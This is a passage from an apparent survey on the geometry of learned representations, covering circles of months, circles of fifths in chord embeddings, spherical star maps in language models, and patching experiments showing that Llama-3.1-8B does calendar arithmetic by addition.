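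This test is looser than the one for months. Karkada and colleagues chose the kernel's two constants by eye, although they say the constants barely affect the patterns, and they judged the agreement from plots. They left out Gemma 2 2B's largest pattern because it mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest.

### Reading dates and coordinates with linear probes

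*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) had already shown that simple probes can recover dates and coordinates from Meta's Llama-2 models. Gurnee and Tegmark fed the models the names of places, people, works and news stories and recorded the activations at each name's last token. For each kind of name, they trained a linear probe, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the activations. The table gives R² on names that were not used to train the probe.

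| What the probe predicts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location of US places | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location of New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Probes that could also fit curved relationships did little better than linear ones, and sometimes worse. It may be surprising that a single direction in the activations can track the date if years lie on a bent, rippled curve.

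Karkada and colleagues use a Fourier series to explain how a probe can recover position from the curve. A weighted sum of sines and cosines can approximate any function of position, including position itself, so a probe can straighten the curve by adding up the modes with suitable weights. The error comes from the missing high-frequency modes.

When many words are evenly spaced around a circle, with positions from −1 to 1, a probe that uses only the slowest frequency recovers 61% of the variance in position. A probe that uses three frequencies recovers 83%, and one that uses ten recovers 94%. In general the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/r, where r is the number of dimensions. On a two-dimensional map it falls only as 1/√r, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions.

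Karkada and colleagues tested this on the Wikipedia embeddings for 1900 to 2020 by training probes on 60 of the years at a time. As they added dimensions, the error on those years fell about as predicted. Gurnee and Tegmark had found something similar in Llama-2, where probes restricted to about a dozen principal components put names in roughly the right order, but predicting the numbers required many more components.

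A probe could produce these results even if the models didn't arrange places smoothly by distance. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that if a model encoded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn each country's average latitude and longitude from its training labels. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so guessing would score 0.5. For Llama-2 70B, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe placed the left-out countries in the right direction relative to others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a genuine spatial feature.

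Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name predicted its coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places with the same name, reached 0.79. These results support the claim that co-occurrence is enough for a rough map. Llama-2 7B's map was more accurate. Its R² on the same places was 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude, and its median error was 758 km, against 2,448 km for the fixed vectors.

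But knowing only the country would give an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was just 0.36 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for the Wikipedia vectors. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the continent's average position. If co-occurrence depended only on distance, two towns 300 km apart would appear together equally often whether or not a border separated them. These results suggest that borders matter a great deal, which would break the symmetry. The test on US states largely avoids this problem because all the states are in one country.

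Spelling also inflates the scores. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), it accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw R² for places worldwide and in the US, though most of what remains reflects information beyond the names. For New York City, either a map or clues in the names could explain the scores. In Gurnee and Tegmark's tests on held-out boroughs there, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

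Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that track location or date. They fixed the activation of one such neuron in Llama-2 7B while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book came out, which changed the decade it predicted. So the model uses some of this information, though the experiment doesn't depend on how the model's representations of dates are arranged.

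### Deleting the month table

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months comes only from how often months appear near each other. If it does, removing those counts should destroy the circle. They set every month-month value of P_ij to P_i P_j, the value expected if months appeared together only by chance, which made all 144 entries of the month table zero. They left every other entry unchanged, so a sentence with both "December" and "January" could still link each of them to "snow".

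They then computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors closely matched the entries the researchers had deleted.

Their explanation is that many words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and for "beach" it is the other way around. Suppose that text has a hidden time of year, t, and that each word i is most common around its own time t_i:

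P(i | t) = P_i (1 + g(t − t_i))

Here g is a curve that peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

where K is another function that depends only on how far apart the two words are in the year. The symmetry therefore extends beyond the months to all the seasonal words. If there are N of them, spread evenly over the year, the largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, because every word adds to the sum. Deleting the month table changes 144 entries by at most 2 each, which can't shift any eigenvalue by more than 24, however large N is. With enough seasonal words, the leading eigenvectors hardly move.

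Real words also differ in other ways, such as being singular or plural. In an extended model, Karkada and colleagues give each word several yes-or-no attributes that affect co-occurrence independently of the season. The seasonal and yes-or-no parts then occupy separate directions, so the circle remains.

To test the explanation on a small scale, they built a table from the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the month-month entries still at zero. The seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. A hundred seasonal words gave a very good reconstruction, and adding seasonal words reduced the error faster than adding random ones. They had identified the seasonal words by how regularly each word's association with the months rises and falls over the year. The small test shows that such words are sufficient,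 but choosing them already relied on the calendar, a weakness that the experiment with the whole vocabulary doesn't have.

The deletion suggests that the month table's symmetry and the circle both come from the time of year, which is cyclic and affects many words at once. The table's symmetry still helps predict the circle's shape, but the circle doesn't depend on that table alone. Low-dimensional embeddings may also represent such a variable more cleanly, because they keep the large shared patterns and drop the small irregular ones. Karkada and colleagues give this as the reason word embeddings with fewer dimensions reflected the geography of the US states more faithfully.

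### From word embeddings to language models

The simplest version of the theory assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but when M* is computed from Wikipedia, about half of its eigenvalues are negative. Embedding models such as word2vec can also fit the negative part of M* because they learn two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for when it serves as context. The dot products of the word vectors then reproduce a version of M* with every negative eigenvalue made positive. Karkada and colleagues show that the Fourier result still holds if the positive and negative parts of M* are both symmetric. However, they estimated their kernels from M* itself because it is much easier. They say this is why their predictions usually get the overall scale of the embeddings wrong, though the predicted frequencies and relative sizes of the modes still appear to be right.

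A larger gap is that the proofs cover models with one vector per word, while a language model changes a word's activations according to its context. For example, "May" is used as a verb much more often than the names of other months, so its word vector lies off the circle, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when finding the circle's plane. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" on its own stayed off the circle through all the layers. When the prompt made clear that it meant the month, it moved towards the circle from layer to layer, a process the theory doesn't describe.

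A later paper, *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (2026), comes closer to language models. It analyses a simplified model in which training chooses the final activations for each context directly, without earlier layers having to compute them. Suppose that changing Monday to Tuesday in a prompt shifts the probabilities of the possible answers by one day, and so on through the week. The paper proves that the best activations and output weights then have the same cyclic symmetry. As with the seasons, the vectors can form a ring but don't have to. For example, if the targets are symmetric under every rearrangement of the days, not just shifts, the vectors end up equally far apart.

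*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports an ordered circle of months in a two-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text to identify which words had already appeared in a passage, rather than to predict the next word. The circle therefore doesn't seem to depend on next-word prediction, which is what one would expect if it came from the statistics of the text.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines activations for weekdays at the end of short passages of web text. Changing the passage mostly shifted the activations for all seven weekdays by the same vector. After subtracting this shift, the researchers found that the activations fell into seven clusters and did not fill the ring between them. This is compatible with the theory, which predicts where the seven words lie but doesn't require points between them to have a meaning. It is evidence against treating the ring as a continuous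 scale that the model moves along as the context changes.

Engels and colleagues found the circles of months and weekdays in language models first, and the explanation based on symmetry came later. Karkada and colleagues present the Lissajous curves and the rate at which probe error falls as new predictions, and they tested both on word embeddings.

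## Musical chords and the night sky

The months form a circle because their co-occurrence hardly changes when the calendar shifts. Storan and colleagues extend this result from shifts to every finite group and to continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere. They test the extension on musical chords, where the order of transformations matters, and on names of stars and constellations.

### From calendar shifts to any group

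Suppose that moving two words x and y by the same transformation g never changes their entry in the co-occurrence matrix:

M*_{gx, gy} = M*_{xy}

Suppose also that exactly one transformation in the group takes any given word to any other, as with the months. If we pick one word as a starting point, every word then corresponds to the transformation that reaches it from there. Storan and colleagues prove that the embedding of the word for g consists of the numbers

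√(λd/n) · ρ(g)_{as}

where ρ is an irrep, ρ(g)_{as} is the entry in row a and column s of its matrix for g, d is the number of rows, n is the number of words, and λ is an eigenvalue of M*.

The proof resembles the calculation for months. By symmetry, the entry of M* for words g and h depends only on g⁻¹h, so we can write it as C(g⁻¹h). Give each word g the vector ρ(g)u, with the same u throughout, and multiply by M*. Substituting h = gk gives

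Σ_h C(g⁻¹h) ρ(h)u = ρ(g) [Σ_k C(k) ρ(k)] u

The matrix in brackets is the same for every word. If u is one of its eigenvectors, with eigenvalue λ, the right-hand side is λρ(g)u, so M* only rescales the pattern.

As with the months, the text determines the sizes of the patterns. In a group where order matters, the text also determines u, which is important for chords.

### Transposing and inverting chords

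Western music divides the octave into twelve steps called semitones and treats notes an octave apart as equivalent. The notes can therefore be numbered like the hours on a clock, with C at 0, C sharp at 1, and so on up to B at 11. A major triad is a chord of three notes at 0, 4 and 7 semitones above its root, so C major is {0, 4, 7}. A minor triad has notes at 0, 3 and 7. With twelve roots, there are 24 major and minor triads in all.

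*Musical Actions of Dihedral Groups* (Crans, Fiore and Satyendra, 2007) describes two ways of moving these chords. Transposition adds the same number to every note. Inversion reflects the clock, replacing each note x with n − x for some fixed n. With n = 0, C major becomes {0, 8, 5}, which is F minor. (Musicians also use "inversion" for putting a different note of a chord in the bass, which is unrelated.) The twelve transpositions and twelve inversions form the symmetry group of a regular twelve-sided polygon, and for any two triads, exactly one of these operations takes the first to the second. The order of operations matters, since transposing C major up a semitone and then inverting it with n = 0 gives E minor, but inverting it first gives F sharp minor.

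If transposition is a symmetry of the statistics, C major and G major appear together as often, relative to chance, as D major and A major. If inversion is also a symmetry, two minor chords appear together as often as two major chords the same interval apart, but there is no new condition on pairs of one major and one minor chord.

### Averaging over the group

No real corpus satisfies these equations exactly. To measure how nearly it does, Storan and colleagues average M* as they did for the months, but over all the entries that the chosen group says should be equal:

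(ΠM*)_{xy} = (1/|G|) Σ_g M*_{gx, gy}

where |G| is the number of transformations. The result is the symmetric matrix closest to M*. Suppose, for example, that the entries for neighbouring seasons are 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 around the year, while each season has 1 with itself and −0.4 with its opposite. Averaging replaces the four neighbouring entries with 0.2 and leaves the rest alone, and the averaged table explains 98% of the variance (R² = 0.98).

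Storan and colleagues applied this to 371 Bach chorales, which contain 24,374 chords, and counted two chords as appearing together if they were at most three places apart. The co-occurrence table for the 24 triads has 300 independent entries. Transposition and inversion reduce these to 19 averages, which explain 82.2% of the variance. When they randomly relabelled the chords 2,000 times, no relabelling explained nearly as much.

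The relabelling test rules out chance, but other symmetries might fit as well or better. Storan and colleagues therefore tried several. Using more averages generally improves the fit, so the number of averages matters when comparing symmetries.

| Assumed symmetry | Number of averages | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Transposition only | 26 | 0.830 |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 0.822 |
| One ring of 24 chords, alternating major and minor | 13 | 0.699 |
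| Each major chord equivalent to its relative minor | 7 | 0.632 |
| The P, L and R operations | 19 | 0.442 |
| Separate rings of major and minor chords | 15 | 0.440 |
| Transposition and inversion, with co-occurrence depending only on distance | 9 | 0.435 |

Adding inversion to transposition removes seven averages and lowers R² by only 0.008. This is good evidence for inversion, but only for the limited condition it adds to transposition.

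The P, L and R operations take C major to C minor, E minor and A minor respectively, each time keeping two of its three notes. Crans and colleagues show that these operations generate the same abstract group as transposition and inversion. The two versions therefore have the same irreps, but they move the chords differently. For example, R followed by L takes C major to F major and A minor to E minor. Under this symmetry, C major would have to appear with A minor as often as F major does with E minor, although the first pair has two notes in common and the second has none. With the same number of averages, the P, L and R version explains barely half as much as transposition and inversion. Predicting the embeddings therefore requires knowing how the group acts on the words as well as which abstract group it is.

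The last row of the table is the closest analogue of the assumption that co-occurrence between months depends only on distance. It allows only two values for the 144 pairs of a major and a minor chord. C major would have to be as closely associated with E flat minor as with A minor, which is clearly not the case in the chorales.

Storan and colleagues also fitted each symmetry to half of the chorales and predicted the embeddings for the other half. The table without averaging did best by a small margin. But with only 12 chorales, transposition and inversion did best, and the unaveraged table needed about 50 to match them. The right symmetry is useful when data are scarce because it pools many noisy counts into a few averages.

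### The circle of fifths

The group of transpositions and inversions has nine irreps. Four represent each element as a single number, and these hardly appear in the embeddings. The other five, E₁ to E₅, represent each element as a 2-by-2 matrix. In E_h, transposing by one semitone rotates the plane by 30h°, and each inversion reflects it.

| Irrep | Rotation per semitone | Arrangement of the twelve major chords |
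|---|---|---|
| E₁ | 30° | Neighbours are one semitone apart |
| E₂ | 60° | Chords six semitones apart coincide |
| E₃ | 90° | Chords four semitones apart coincide |
| E₄ | 120° | Chords three semitones apart coincide |
| E₅ | 150° | Neighbours are seven semitones apart |

If u points at an angle φ, a major chord with root m sits at 30hm° + φ. For a minor chord, the reflection changes φ to −φ before the rotation, so a minor chord with root n sits at 30hn° − φ. The major and minor chords therefore lie on the same circle, with the major chords rotated by 2φ relative to the minor chords.

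Musicians call an interval of seven semitones a fifth. In E₅, a fifth rotates the plane by 7 × 150° = 1,050°, which is three full turns less 30°. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and going around the plane in order gives C, G, D, A and so on through all twelve chords. This is the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to describe how keys and chords are related.

Symmetry doesn't determine φ. If φ were −45°, each major chord would coincide with its relative minor, the minor chord whose root is three semitones lower. The fourth row of the table of symmetries assumes this, and it fits the data less well than transposition and inversion with φ left free.

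Storan and colleagues say that their theory derives the circle of fifths, but the symmetry alone allows five kinds of circle. E₅, the circle of fifths, is the largest in the chorales, presumably because Bach so often puts chords a fifth apart near each other. A composer who moved mostly by semitones could produce equally symmetric statistics in which E₁ is the largest.

The embeddings computed from the chorales match the prediction closely. In the leading plane, the average cosine similarity per chord was 0.98, compared with 0.40 for relabelled chords. In the next two planes, it was 0.94 and 0.80. But these figures add little evidence beyond the R² of 0.822, because the predictions use averages from the same table, and a symmetric enough table must produce such circles.

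*Modeling Stylistic Co-evolution in Symbolic Music Heritage Collections* (He, Smirnov and Li, 2026) describes ChordBERT, a small transformer that learns to fill in missing chords. Its main training corpus consists of about 680,000 chord progressions, mostly from popular music. Storan and colleagues ran the chorales through ChordBERT and averaged its activations for each triad. The chords again lay on interleaved circles of fifths, with a cosine similarity of 0.91, against 0.29 for relabelled chords. This result doesn't follow from the theorem. The test is also somewhat favourable to the theory, because Storan and colleagues chose the third layer for the match between its main directions and E₅, and estimated C from the activations themselves instead of the model's training text.

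### Chords in other music

Researchers had seen the circle of fifths in embeddings well before there was a theorem about it. *JamBot* (2017) reports it for a network that generates pop music. The circle was absent in a network trained on a version of the data with shifted keys. This might be because moving every song into one key would destroy the symmetry under transposition, but that network's vocabulary also left out some of the chords.

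In *Chord Embeddings*, Lahnala, Kambhatla and colleagues (2021) trained word2vec on 88,874 songs from a website of chord charts and found the circle. Exact symmetry would place every major chord at the same distance from its relative minor, but G major was closer to E minor than A flat major was to F minor. The website's users favour chords that are easy to play on a guitar, and the relationships between common chords were clearer.

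In *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings*, Ebrahimzadeh, Bernardes and Stober (2026) trained word2vec on chords from Beethoven's piano sonatas. They then repeated the training with every passage transposed into all twelve keys, which made transposition an exact symmetry of the data. A minor chord's two nearest minor chords were the ones a fifth away 77% of the time with the original data, and always with the transposed data. The error in matching the embeddings to a transposed copy of themselves fell from 0.464 to 0.074. The researchers acknowledge that some of this consistency is built into the transposed data. But the original music already gave nearly the right circle, so approximate symmetry was enough.

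Their results also suggest that inversion is only a rough symmetry outside Bach. If it were exact, major and minor chords would fit an ideal circle of fifths equally well, apart from noise in training. After Beethoven's music was transposed into all keys, the distances between chords had a correlation with those on the ideal circle of 0.87 for major chords and 0.96 for minor chords. For songs by the Beatles, the correlations were 0.91 for major chords and 0.78 for minor chords.

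When Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues shuffled the chords across the whole Beethoven corpus, most of the structure disappeared. Shuffling them only within each passage preserved the order of the circle. This fits the statistical explanation, which depends on which chords appear near each other, not on their exact order. Shuffling across the corpus makes all pairs of chords about equally associated, so, as with the seasons, there is no reason to place any two chords closer together than the rest.

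### A sphere of stars

From Earth, the stars seem to lie on a sphere. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a representation of this sphere in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each name into 25 prompts, such as "the closest constellation to X is", none of which mentioned coordinates.

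At each layer, they took the eight directions in which the activations varied most and fitted a linear map from these to the objects' true positions. They tested it by leaving out one object at a time and predicting its position. In six of the seven models, predictions from the best layers explained 65% to 85% of the variance in position, with a median error of 12° to 21°. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the recovered map of the sky is blurred but recognisable.

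Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that longitude on a flat star chart contributed nothing to the distances between activations once they had accounted for the stars' positions on a sphere. A flat chart was a natural alternative to the sphere because Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had read latitude and longitude from Llama-2, but it has to cut the sky along some line, which puts neighbouring stars on opposite edges. The stars' distances from the Earth had no consistent effect either.

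The sphere was prominent only when the prompts asked what was nearby. With prompts about an object's temperature, age or discovery, the same eight directions contained almost no information about its position.

### Harmonics beyond the sphere

Spherical harmonics are the sphere's counterpart to sines and cosines. They come in degrees ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each degree has 2ℓ + 1 independent patterns, which get finer as the degree increases. The three patterns of degree 1 are a point's coordinates x, y and z. Degree 2 has five, including xy and 3z² − 1, which is high at both poles and low around the equator. Rotating the sphere turns each pattern into a mixture of patterns of the same degree, so the patterns of each degree form an irrep of the rotation group.

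Many different rotations take one star to another, since the sphere can also turn about the star itself. Storan and colleagues therefore prove a separate version of their theorem for this case. Suppose the co-occurrence of two objects is C(t), where t is the cosine of the angle between them. The embedding of an object at position p then consists of the numbers √c_ℓ · Y(p), for every harmonic Y of degree ℓ, with

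c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt

The integral runs from −1 to 1, and P_ℓ is a standard polynomial, with P₁ = t and P₂ = (3t² − 1)/2.

Degree 1 alone gives a round sphere, but it appears alone only if C is a straight line in t. Suppose instead that C(t) = (1 + t)²/4, which is 1 for objects in the same place, 0.25 for objects 90° apart and 0 for objects on opposite sides of the sky. This expands to 1/4 + t/2 + t²/4. The t term gives c₁ = 1/6 and the t² term gives c₂ = 1/30, so the five patterns of degree 2 also appear, with an eigenvalue a fifth as large as that of degree 1. They bend the sphere into further dimensions, much as the twice-a-year wave bends the ring of months.

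Storan and colleagues looked for these patterns in the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had released. In Mistral Large 2, the first four directions of variation are mainly degree 1, the next four mainly degree 2, and degree 3 follows. The theory predicts three directions of degree 1 and then five of degree 2. The extra direction in the first group mostly separates stars from constellations, as Berdnikov and Liokumovich had already noticed. Five of the seven models had roughly this order. Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the order was scrambled.

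They then compared the positions of individual objects with the predicted positions. In Mistral Large 2, the average cosine similarity was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 when they shuffled the objects. They searched for the best-matching directions within a slightly larger set, which favors a higher similarity, but they ran the same search on the shuffled data.

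Berdnikov and Liokumovich, who discovered the representation, reported that it is a sphere. Storan and colleagues conclude that it is instead a set of spherical harmonics. This overstates the disagreement, because the degree-1 part is a round sphere, and adding the other degrees bends it without tearing it. Storan and colleagues do add the prediction of further harmonics, since Berdnikov and Liokumovich fitted only the sphere's three coordinates.

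The symmetry in the activations is rather rough. If a representation were rotationally symmetric, the dot product of two objects' activations would depend only on the angle between the objects in the sky. This angle explained 40% to 58% of the variance in the dot products in the five successful models, 24% in Mixtral-8x22B and 7% in gpt-oss-120b. Low degrees should also come first in any representation that varies smoothly across the sky, symmetric or not. The fairly clean separation between degrees is better evidence of symmetry, because a smooth but asymmetric representation would tend to mix them.

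### Four star guides

To connect the harmonics to text, Storan and colleagues examined 24 public-domain astronomy books. Many are organised around myths or telescopes, but a few take the reader across the sky from one object to the next. To find these, they calculated D, the correlation across pairs of objects between the pair's entry in M* and the cosine of the angle between them, and kept the books in which D was significantly above chance at the 5% level. Four books passed, with 131,000 tokens in total and 39 objects that appeared often enough to use.

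In the embeddings from these four books, the average cosine similarity with the true sphere was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. For degree 2, it was 0.39, only just above the 0.35 cutoff for the top 5% of shuffles, which averaged 0.27.

The degree-1 result is weak evidence because the selection nearly guarantees it. Since P₁(t) = t, c₁ measures how strongly co-occurrence rises with the cosine of the angle, and D measures nearly the same thing. The figures for the nine leading candidates show how closely c₁ and D agree.

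| Book | D | Estimated c₁ | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Round the Year with the Stars* | 0.45 | 1.98 | Yes |
| *A Field Book of the Stars* | 0.34 | 1.69 | Yes |
| *Astronomy for Young Australians* | 0.26 | 1.16 | Yes |
| *Astronomy with an Opera-Glass* | 0.22 | 0.86 | Yes |
| *Half-Hours with the Telescope* | 0.14 | 0.34 | No |
| *Recreations in Astronomy* | 0.11 | 0.19 | No |
| *Astronomy for Amateurs* | 0.02 | −0.03 | No |
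| *Pleasures of the Telescope* | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| *Astronomy for Young Folks* | −0.08 | −0.21 | No |

Shuffling the objects after choosing the books doesn't correct for the selection, although Storan and colleagues are right that a high D doesn't by itself ensure that the harmonics will appear. They could have chosen the books by their tables of contents, or used half of the objects to choose the books and tested the other half. The degree-2 result depends less directly on the selection, but it is much weaker.

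They attribute the weaker fit in the books to the small amount of text. To check this, they assumed that co-occurrence depends only on angle, using the relationship they had estimated from the books, and simulated the counts that a corpus of this size would produce. Ninety per cent of the simulated scores fell between 0.27 and 0.56, so 0.55 is a good result for so little text. The simulations reached Mistral Large 2's score of 0.92 with 32 to 64 times as much data, or roughly 4 to 8 million tokens of star guides, which a large model could plausibly have been trained on.

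This answers the objection that the fit is too weak for the theory to be right. It doesn't show that more star guides would make the sphere clearer, because the symmetry in question is built into the simulation. The books also scored higher than about 93% of the simulations, as one might expect if the selection favoured books whose counts happened to fit well.

General text doesn't seem to contain the sphere. In 17 million tokens of Wikipedia, D was 0.01, partly because names such as Peacock and Mimosa usually refer to something else. An embedding with one fixed vector per word would therefore be unlikely to arrange these names on a sphere. A language model might do so because a prompt about neighbours in the sky brings out what it learned from star guides. That would also explain why the sphere fades with other prompts. The theorem doesn't cover this effect of the prompt, just as it doesn't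 cover "May" moving towards the circle of months.

Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words have no such symmetry. They chose months, chords and celestial objects because the statistics of these words are demonstrably symmetric, and the calendar, music theory and astronomy suggested each symmetry group in advance. The theory gives no comparable starting point for words such as the names of emotions or legal terms.

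It is also unclear what the models use the sphere for. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked for coordinates directly and let the models reason first, the models placed most of the stars and other single objects within 1° of their true positions, far more accurately than the sphere does. gpt-oss-120b did this for over 70% of them, although its activations contained hardly any trace of a sphere.

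## Whether language models compute with the predicted geometry

A model could arrange the months in a circle without using the circle to calculate anything. To test whether a model uses such a shape, researchers change its activations partway through a prompt and check whether the output changes as it would if the model used it. They have done this in detail for two tasks, with opposite results. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B seems to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition, without moving around the circle of months. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line of text by shifting one curve in its activations along another.

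### Changing the day on the circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs, rather than reasoning about symmetry, to find circles of days and months. An SAE tends to split a circle into many features with similar directions, so they grouped similar features and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the clearest groups were circles of days, months and twentieth-century years. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles of days and months, with "winter" between December and January on the month circle.

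They then wrote 49 questions about which day comes a given number of days after another, and 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the month questions correctly but only 29 of the day questions, and Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 answered only 10 month questions and 8 day questions correctly, about as many as guessing would give. GPT-2 has the circles too, so having them is not enough for a model to calculate with them.

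To test whether the two more capable models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations at the day's name to a circle with seven evenly spaced points. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about Thursday. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last position in the prompt. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

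The intervention also worked, though somewhat less well, in the plane they had found by grouping SAE features. This plane transferred better to a different layer. A circle they had fitted to the calendar questions at layer 8 had almost no effect at layer 6, while the SAE plane from layer 8 worked slightly better at layer 6 than at layer 8.

These results are strong evidence about where the model gets the day from, but they provide little evidence about what it does next. Someone could read the hour from a clock face, write it down as a number and add on paper. Moving the clock's hand would change their answer, even though they never rotated anything. Engels and colleagues describe the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, which is a stronger claim than their interventions support.

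### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early" on a given day moved Mistral's activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the following day. If this is right, the ring might represent time continuously.

*Spokes, not a Ring* tests this with explicit clock times, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. The time of day moved a weekday's activation around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as the time of day did. The researchers then changed the activation for "Wednesday" in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to Thursday along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. An equally large change off the ring, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, shifted the prediction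 by one to two hours.

They also moved the layer 2 activation around the ring at constant speed. Activations in later layers changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, as one would expect if the model distinguished seven separate days. When they did the same at layer 28, close to the output, the model's predictions changed more smoothly.

These results weaken the case for a continuous scale of time, but they don't count against calculating by rotation, because moving a whole number of days around the ring always ends at one of the seven points.

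### Rotating August or adding to 8

If January is at 30° and each month adds 30°, August is at 240°. Six months are half a turn, and 240° + 180° = 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or February. A model that worked this way would be using the clock algorithm from modular addition, with a period of 12. A model could instead treat August as the number 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February.

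*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) compared these explanations in Llama-3.1-8B, using ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours with steps of up to two full cycles. For steps within one cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours.

The mistakes language models make already suggest that they use addition rather than rotation. Rotation treats all months alike, so "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January". Feucht and colleagues numbered the months from January, the weekdays from Monday and the hours from midnight, and grouped the questions by the sum before wrapping around.

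| Percentage correct, by size of the sum | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the first cycle | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| In the second cycle | 68 | 88 | 81 |
| In the third cycle | 31 | 25 | 18 |

Larger sums also tend to involve larger steps, which could be harder for other reasons, but the gap remains when the steps are at most twelve months. Of those questions, the model correctly answered all 66 that stay within the calendar year. Its overall accuracy was 82%, so it got only about two thirds of the other 78 right.

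### Finding the sum at layer 18

To find where the model combines the month with the number of steps, Feucht and colleagues used patching, which replaces part of the activations from one prompt with the same part from another. They trained a search procedure to find a few directions in the activations, eight for months, that carry one piece of information. If the directions carry the starting month, copying that part of the activations from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

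At the last position in the prompt, just before the neurons of layer 18, patching the starting month gave the expected answer in 93% of new test pairs, and patching the number of steps did so in 98%. Just after those neurons, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 points, but patching the resulting month now succeeded 85% of the time. Much of the combining of the two inputs therefore happens in the neurons of layer 18. The researchers ran the search procedure separately for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, and it selected the same layer each time.

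If the model had rotated the starting month, a circle for the resulting month should appear at this point. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find one at the last position until layers 22 to 25. But they looked only in the five directions in which the activations varied most, so they may have missed an earlier circle. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues had seen a circle for the answer only after subtracting everything that depended on the starting day alone or the number of steps alone.

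A more convincing test moved activations between tasks. When the researchers patched the layer-18 result from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to output 14 (8 + 6). Questions whose answer was March gave 3 or 15, depending on the sum. The patched model produced the expected sum over 60% of the time, counting an "echo" in which it output 114 instead of 14, and it never output a month. On a circle with a period of 12, 3 and 15 would be the same point, so they couldn't have given different numbers.

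Patching also worked in the other direction. Patching in the result of "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a month question with February. Across sums of different sizes, these patches succeeded about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. The search procedure had never trained on such transfers between tasks, so its training can't explain their success.

Patching also located many of the mistakes. For questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patched addition prompt still gave the right sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases, the model had calculated the sum (30 in this example) but failed to convert it to the right month (June).

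### Circles with a period of ten

The model does use circles to add, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps rather than every 12 like the months. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations for ordinary sums to detect sines and cosines of different periods, and found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the same probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, the activations again lay on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

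The sum 14 is at 144° on the circle with period 10, the same position as 4 and 24. On the circle with period 5, it is at 288°, the same position as 4, 9 and 19. Short periods separate neighbouring numbers clearly, but these two put 4 and 14 in the same position, so the model needs a longer period, such as 20 or 50, to distinguish them.

To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers moved its activations on them to the points for a different sum. For example, with "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked well on average, but only when they made the circles ten times their normal size. The results also varied a lot between prompts, and the change largely failed for "three months after January". The researchers acknowledge that these features alone may not override the rest of the computation.

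They also looked for the neurons that do the addition by selecting those in layer 18 whose outputs pointed largely into the directions that carry the answer to ordinary sums. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, passed their threshold. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they set the activations of these neurons, or of all the others in the layer, to zero. The calendar questions have steps of at most one cycle.

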